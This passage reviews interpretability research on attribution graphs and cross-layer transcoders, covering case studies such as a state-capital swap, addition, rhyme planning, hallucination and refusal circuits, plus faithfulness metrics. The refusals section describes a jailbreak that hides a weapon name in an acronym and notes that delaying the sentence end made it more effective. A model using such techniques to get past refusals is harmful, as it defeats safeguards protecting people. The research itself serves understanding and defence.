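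Swapping the state is a harder test, because the model should then give one particular wrong answer. The team traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention. The team suggests that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

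This finding has been reproduced more cleanly than any other from Haiku. The circuit-tracer demonstration showed that the California swap also works in Gemma 2 2B. Lin suppressed the steps one at a time on the same prompt, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, without the Texas step and "Texas" without the "capital" step. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that other groups have reproduced many of the Haiku results, although the behaviours and mechanisms in small models are often less exciting.

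A medical case has the same structure. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asks for one other symptom to check for. Haiku answers "visual disturbances". The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but it activates preeclampsia features, mainly through the pregnancy and the high blood pressure. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. Decreased appetite fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, and features for those disorders had also been active in the original run.

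Another medical graph was much less clear. Haiku suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain, a question that helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the features for coronary disease got only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the team couldn't tell whether Haiku was comparing the two diagnoses.

### The same circuit in several languages

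Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. One group of features represents smallness, another represents the request for an opposite, and a third tracks the language of the prompt. The groups that the graphs share contain 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts.

The researchers could change the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language each time. This swap required setting the features to six times their normal activation. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced opposites of "hot", also in the prompt's language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The features shared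 across languages often have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

Some of this also appears in small open models. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball. Anthropic has also used the open tools to study multilingual features in Llama 3.2 1B.

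### Adding two numbers

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The graph shows parallel paths to this answer. On the path for magnitude, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to promote 95. The graph has nothing like the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, although Haiku describes that method when asked how it got the answer.

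Features like "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" work like entries in a memorised addition table. A simple argument explains why the model needs them. Suppose a single feature could detect directly that two digits add up to 5. A feature's preactivation is a sum, with one contribution p from the first digit and another contribution q from the second. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the feature would need p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) both to exceed its threshold. But

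[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

so at least one of the sums on the right must exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. Some intermediate step is therefore unavoidable. The argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder's features.

The interventions mostly fit the two-path account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, activity fell along the whole last-digit path, while the magnitude path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91, although adding the 6 to itself would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are largely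 independent, but the two-path account doesn't predict what the last-digit path does when it loses an input.

The addition features are also active in text that isn't explicitly about arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-plus-9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last two digits are again 59 plus 36. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute when the latest measurement ended. That measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

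A lookup table may not be the best description of how models add. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an attribution graph shows how a model computed one sum, not how it adds any two numbers. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition don't recover that structure. Transcoder training rewards features for preserving information but not geometry, so it may split a smooth curve into many separate features. The lookup features could then cause the answer and still describe the general algorithm poorly.

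### Planning a rhyme

In one example, the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because Haiku writes one token at a time, it could write most of the line without planning and choose a rhyming word only at the end, which is what Lindsey and colleagues expected to find.

The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break, before Haiku has written any of the new line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which feed into features at the end of the new line that promote "rabbit".

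To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The rabbit features also affect the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", they activate features for comparisons. With the rabbit features suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison.

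The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem opened with moonlight and originally ended its next line with "night". After the injection, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new ending doesn't rhyme, but the rest of the line leads to it naturally.

But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the CLT has no features for some of the words, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

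Researchers have since tested several other models, and the results are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the future word fits. Haiku did both in the rabbit poem.

Their simplest test requires a model to plan only the next two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "a" or "an" based on the noun that will follow. The largest Qwen-3 model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts where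 a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. So the mid-sized models have a rudimentary form of the mechanism but often don't use it strongly enough.

For couplets, the Qwen-3 circuit looks more like the improvisation that the Haiku team had expected. The model starts the new line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark the line as almost over make the model attend back to the end of the previous line, where it gets the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the opening line, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the new wording didn't prepare for the rhyme, since the models were just as likely to reach it from their original wording.

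Models also differ in where they keep the planned word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten models with probes and activation patching, without transcoders. In the largest models, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme. The team then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and five attention heads that read from the rhyming word accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, this had almost no effect. Those models kept using the rhyming word itself, although the same information was present at the line break. The patching results for each layer rest on only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is large.

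Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. In most models, adding that difference at a single token near the end of the opening line changed the rhyme of the next line about as often as the models normally rhyme. It could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

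Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the opening line and the final word, then asking each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Steering the last word of the opening line changes the sound that the model has to match, so it would work even if the model only looked back for that sound when it reached the end of the new line. A line can also lead to its rhyme more often than chance without doing so reliably. It seems safe to say that many models carry information about the rhyme forward and that this information influences what they write. There is much less evidence that open models choose a specific word at the line break and build the line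 around it, as Haiku did.

For example, Gemma 2 2B completes the carrot prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that suppressing the model's "habit" features didn't change the earlier words of the line. The paper's working hypothesis is that the model improvised the line.

### Known and unknown names

When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologetically responds that it can't find a record of such a person. Outside the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a guess, "Pickleball". Haiku learned not to guess from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

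In the graph for the apology, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on any chat prompt feed directly into them, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

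If this is right, activating the "known answer" features should produce a hallucination. When the team did this on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport (in some cases chess). Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be strong relative to the features' normal activity. The team concludes that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Earlier research with SAEs independently supports the general idea, as it also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model answers.

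The circuit may also explain a real hallucination. When the team asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the Haiku study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active and suppressing "can't answer". When the team suppressed those "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

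So familiarity with the name seems to have suppressed Haiku's default refusal to answer, even though the model lacked the answer. Once it had started to respond, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible guess. This explains one kind of hallucination, but others may have different causes.

### Refusals and a jailbreak

Lindsey and colleagues also studied which features contribute to Haiku's refusals across 200 harmful requests, and found several dozen that were consistently influential. Features for particular dangers, which are mostly active on ordinary text, feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are mostly active in chats. The team suggests that the model learns about many kinds of harm during its initial training, and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

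Researchers also traced a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt contains an innocent-looking phrase whose initial letters spell the name of a weapon. It instructs Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon, without reasoning step by step. Haiku writes the word and starts to comply, then refuses in the next sentence.

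The graph suggests that Haiku wrote the word without first understanding it. As with the acronym in the 18-layer model, separate paths each promote one letter, and their effects add up only at the output. Features for the weapon don't form along the way, so nothing activates the refusal features.

That doesn't explain why Haiku fails to refuse once it has written the word. When someone asks directly how to make the weapon, features for making the weapon activate the "harmful request" features. In the jailbreak, those features for making the weapon became strongly active only after Haiku had restated the request in its own words. The team hypothesized that Haiku had failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated one of these features earlier, as soon as Haiku had spelled the word, at ten times its later strength. This activated the "harmful request"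 features and could make Haiku refuse at once. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely response.

The refusal came at the start of a new sentence, and the graph has features for sentence beginnings that help promote the word "However". The team reasoned that a prompt delaying the end of the sentence would also delay the refusal. They tried one, and it made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. This is useful evidence because it tests a prediction from the graph without changing the model's activations.

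Even so, the graph omits an important part of the mechanism. When the team switched off the sentence features with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without the "However", but it continued to comply when attention could respond to the change. The sentence features must therefore act largely by changing what the model attends to. The case also covers just one jailbreak. Hanna and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, nobody had used circuits to study refusals or jailbreaks systematically.

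### Images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. A separate vision network turns each image into 256 tokens, which enter the language model alongside the text. The team trained per-layer transcoders on both kinds of input.

Their main intervention resembles the swap of Texas for California. They gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, and traced the same words with a picture of Earth. They then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, which changed the later features and the output to Earth. Pictures of planets also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, which weren't in the pictures. Features that combine an object's appearance with its meaning appeared only from around layer 20 of 34.

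For an image of the incomplete sum 1 + 2, the team found visual features for the numeral 3. They also report features for ranges of digits and for modular arithmetic, similar to the addition features in Haiku. However, they couldn't always tell whether a feature was helping to compute the answer or just representing it.

Yang and colleagues also traced an error in which the model, shown a hand with six fingers, answers that it has five. The graph has a direct path from the image, through features that link the appearance of a hand with the number five, to the answer "5". The team found no feature for six in the graph, and the logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting. The team suspects that the vision network passes on too little information about the extra finger, but also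 considers it possible that the language model doesn't use that information.

The evidence here is weaker than for Haiku. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with the transcoders already substituted in, so the experiments test this modified model and not the original. They studied only one model and judged the effects by inspection, and people had to label and group the features by hand. Images make that work take longer. Collecting examples to label the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took about 20 hours on an H100, and many of the visual features were near-duplicates.

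## How closely does a traced circuit match the real model?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it explains the original model only to the extent that the two models work alike. They can be compared on their outputs, their activations at each layer, and the mechanism that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. Circuit tracing is meant to find the mechanism, which is the hardest of the three to check. Most published accuracy figures are for outputs and activations, and a CLT can do well on both while getting the mechanism wrong.

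### Same output

The local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so a meaningful test has to use the full replacement model, which has no error corrections. In this test, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model built from their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the next token 50% of the time. They used random snippets of text, but kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher.

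The figure depends a lot on the model and the text. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a narrow set of task prompts. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50% for varied text.

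*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so even a perfect match can't distinguish two models that behave alike but work differently. This is true of the output test, but CLT training also compares the output of every MLP layer.

### Same activations

The usual measure is normalised error, the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the CLT's reconstruction as a share of the total variation in those outputs. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. On Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

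CLTs trained on open models also leave much of the variance unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs with about 1.2 million features on Qwen3-8B-Base. A CLT with the JumpReLU activation function left 32% of the variance unexplained. Their method, which fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training decide how to divide them among the layers, left 27%.

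These averages hide large differences between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few of the 36 layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. The new method lowered it by less than two percentage points in those middle layers. This is a problem for circuit tracing because the more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers, and a graph without them is mostly a list of input and output words.

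Larger CLTs match the model more closely, but the improvement is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a CLT roughly 75 times as large. This is a rough extrapolation, because the CLTs they compared differ only fourfold in size.

### Completeness and replacement scores

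Reconstruction error counts every inaccuracy, including those that don't matter for the output under study. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use two scores that measure how much of the influence in a graph runs through features and how much comes from error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the embeddings rather than from error nodes. It is the sum of the embeddings' entries in the output's row of the influence matrix B. In the earlier toy graph, the embedding's influence is 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.8.

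The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature and for the output, it takes the share of the direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the toy graph, the logit and F1 get no direct input from the error node, so both have a share of 1. F2 gets a quarter of its input from the error node, so its share is 0.75. The logit has a weight of 1 by definition, and F1 and F2 each have their influence, 0.8, as their weight:

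completeness = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 2.4 / 2.6 ≈ 0.92

The replacement score is usually much lower than completeness because errors compound along a path. Suppose a graph is a single chain of five steps, and at each step 10% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Model and text | Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
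| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer model, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Same model and prompt | per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (Draye and colleagues) | cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts (Zhuo and colleagues) | cross-layer, new method | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The prompt in the first two rows is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The figures from Draye and colleagues are for small models, and Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts with an easy next token, so the rows aren't a ranking.

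A change to the model can make a CLT match it less well with little effect on completeness. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to change one fact at a time, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They then traced the edited model with the CLT for the unedited one. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. Training the CLT further on the edited model, using general text, didn't restore the replacement score. After a model update, a CLT can therefore fail on prompts about what changed even if it still works on most others.

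The scores can also get worse even as the replacement model's predictions get closer to the original model's. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by Lindsey and colleagues, describes an attempt to train GPT-2 transcoders directly on the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

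All of these figures are for computed graphs. The simplified supernode diagrams in the case studies have no scores. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

### Right outputs by the wrong steps

None of the measures so far compares the CLT's mechanisms with the model's. A CLT that reconstructed every activation perfectly would have no error nodes, so it would score 1.0 on both completeness and replacement, even if it computed those activations differently from the model.

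*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small, preliminary example. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, handling each number separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns to do the same. But when Olah made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder formed a feature that recognises this whole input and produces the whole answer, which the original model doesn't have. The transcoder memorised the input because one active feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty than three, and the effect grew with the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

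Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, since their features can write to later layers and so skip the steps in between. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

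e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are the same, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when the first pair differs, and g + h is 1 when the second pair differs. The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The answer is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The true circuit therefore has two hops, from the inputs to the comparisons and from the comparisons to the answer.

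The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Stripped down to those four features, the CLT's method is

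i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This sum equals the original network's answer on all 16 training inputs. But it is a lookup table with four entries, each of which goes from input to answer in one hop, and it doesn't use *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*. The two can differ on other inputs. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0. Changing a value inside the network can also reveal the difference. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, setting *e* to zero changes the original's answer from 1 to 0, while the lookup table predicts no change.

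A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data recovered the second step. This was nearly unavoidable, because the transcoder's first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because adding a decoder vector to an active feature increases the penalty much less than activating another feature. The penalty uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joint length is √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a combined length of 9. The penalty's tanh function widens the gap because it flattens as lengths increase. The reconstruction loss doesn't counteract this, because it depends only on whether each layer's output is right.

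### Do real CLTs take such shortcuts?

A toy network with only 16 possible inputs makes it unusually easy for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to act as a lookup table. A real language model has far too many possible inputs for a CLT to list, so the CLT may have to learn more of the model's true structure.

Still, Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders spread them evenly. They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a passage of the MIT software licence that the model has memorised, where the next word is "sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart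 to these features and suggested pure memorisation. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features play a real role in the model, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be wrong in other ways.

Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base shows a milder version of the pattern. It used 13.8 features per token in layer 3 and only 0.9 in the last layer, which the team attributes partly to early features writing to later layers. But layer 16 used the most features per token, so most feature activity had not shifted to the earliest layers.

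Ameisen and colleagues knew that CLTs shorten paths and considered this mainly an advantage. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Long chains of amplification are harder to read. They are also fragile, because a single missing feature can cut off everything before it. The team acknowledges that the CLT graph leaves out some interactions as a result. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the CLT graph shows none of this.

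A shorter path may be a better description if the skipped layers only repeat a signal, but it leaves out a step of the reasoning if they compute something new from that signal. A reader can't determine which happened from a CLT graph alone.

Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, whether or not they are faithful. In the "telephone" example, the two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness, and a crude calculation suggests that path length could explain most of the gap in replacement. Treating each graph as a single chain with the Copenhagen path lengths gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This calculation is only suggestive because it mixes numbers from two prompts, but it is a reason not to treat a higher replacement score as evidence of a more faithful mechanism.

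### Disturbing both models

A more direct test of mechanism is to disturb the model and check whether the effects match those the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and recording how much the activations of later features changed. The size of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and 1 means the same order.) A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching it off better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

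The 0.72 figure probably overstates how closely the traced circuit's mechanisms match the model's. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and constrained patching guarantees that direct effects within that range match the graph. The comparison also ignored signs, so a feature that excited its target would still have counted as a match if the graph showed it suppressing that target.

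The team's broader test has fewer guarantees. They made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared how it spread. One layer later, the two results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could end up very wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation that would otherwise limit it.

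On this test, larger CLTs predicted the direction of changes slightly less faithfully and their size less accurately, even though they match the model's outputs and activations better. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs, though errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones. Predictions of an intervention's effects therefore deserve some trust a layer or two later, but much less at the far end of a long path.

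### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can also trace a behaviour that has already been worked out by other means. For example, GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. A 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in the model's MLP layers that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

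Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on this model, traced that one prompt, and then varied the starting year to see what the most influential features did. Some were clearly relevant to the task: in ordinary text, they were most active just before the larger numbers, in one case even when the number was a date in Roman numerals. Using the CLT, Goodfire found these features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study.

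The task seemed to be divided differently among the features, though. The most influential feature for one likely answer promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 90. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11. The team notes that such features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons in the 2023 study do. Another feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, and a fairly influential one favoured small numbers, which is wrong for the task.

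Some of this may be an artefact of choosing features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to 11. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation and picked the clearest examples by hand. Still, the CLT found relevant parts of a known mechanism but didn't reproduce it as researchers had described it. Someone with only the graph would probably have concluded that GPT-2 relies more on memorised cases than the earlier study suggests.

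### How strong is the intervention evidence?

The main evidence for the circuits in Haiku comes from interventions in the original model. As with the acronym, the team often used very strong interventions and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, and some effects on later features were true by construction. All of this makes the experiments more likely to succeed. The team also usually changed a whole supernode at once, which can provide evidence for the group's role but not for individual edges in the graph.

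Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting validation "very coarse". In principle, a graph predicts how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but the experiments check only a small part of these predictions. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in Haiku's output the most important evidence, because constrained patching doesn't guarantee them.

The most convincing experiments change the model's answer to a specific one, as in the California swap, because general damage to the model would rarely produce "Sacramento". Controls also help. Friedman and Song compared selected groups of features in Gemma 2 2B with random groups of the same size, and chose the best strength and range of layers for every group, including the random ones. The selected features still moved the target logit substantially further, so a lucky choice of layer can't explain the difference.

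Success on the published cases is also weak evidence about a typical prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but that figure is a judgement of usefulness that was not backed by a test of accuracy, and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The 50% agreement and the 0.72 correlation do come from samples of ordinary text, but none of these figures gives the probability that a particular published circuit is correct.

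Even a clean, specific intervention can confirm a wrong circuit. In the Boolean network with a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, the CLT's feature for this input writes *e*, *g* and the final answer together. Removing everything it writes from the original network changes the answer from 1 to 0, as the one-hop graph predicts. Removing only what it writes to the first layer has the same result, because the real second layer then has nothing to combine. Both results match the graph's prediction, although the network never used the shortcut. To expose the error, a researcher would have to separate what the CLT's features bundle together, for example by disturbing *e* alone, or cut the connection between the two layers. In a real language model, that requires finding the intermediate step by a method other than the CLT, which missed it.

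## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph can have every edge correct and still lack the step that explains the output. It takes the model's attention patterns as given, omits inactive features, and covers only one prompt. Where the transcoder reconstructs the model badly, paths end at error nodes. Someone then has to turn the hundreds of remaining nodes into an explanation that people can follow.

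### Why the model looked where it did

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts that the next word is "Sally". In the graph, "Sally" features at the first mention of the name have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the logit. These edges show that the earlier mention contributed to the prediction, but the graph can't show why attention heads read from that position rather than from another word in the prompt, because the method freezes attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression, since earlier work on two-layer models had explained the same behaviour with induction heads.

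The gap matters more when nobody can guess the missing step. The team asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to features for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The team then found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role, but the team could only conjecture how they direct attention. Attention isn't central to most of the published case studies. The team says this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases.

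Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a repair. To decide where to read, an attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. It uses the residual stream at the position doing the reading (the query) and at the position it might read from (the key):

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

W is a matrix that the head's weights determine. If a sparse autoencoder splits x(q) into features with activations fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and x(k) into features with activations gⱼ and directions dⱼ, multiplying out gives

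score ≈ Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ), summed over all pairs of a query feature i and a key feature j

plus terms for the constants and the reconstruction errors. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With a hundred active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the top of the list.

A transcoder graph also doesn't show which attention heads carried a given edge. An edge can span many layers, and at each layer the information can either stay where it is or pass through a head. With ten heads per layer and five layers in between, that makes at least 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge then passes through a chain of heads, and the software can record each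 head's share. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, which was the reason for using transcoders, so these edges may hold only for inputs very close to the one traced.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". To test this, the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" position, but only as an input to the attention scores of roughly 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The test needed that many heads because others took over when some stopped attending. When the team froze the attention of all the other heads, changing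 fewer than half as many was enough.

The repair also partly confirmed the conjecture about 1945. The relevant heads generally attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at a wrong option changed Haiku's choice. It is still unclear how those features arise, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from the question.

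Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The team found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the right colour and compares it with the stated one. In both cases, the features that decide the answer get much of their input from similar features at the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. When the team suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only as inputs to these heads' attention scores, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to be involved when Haiku checks whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads can't represent a mechanism like this.

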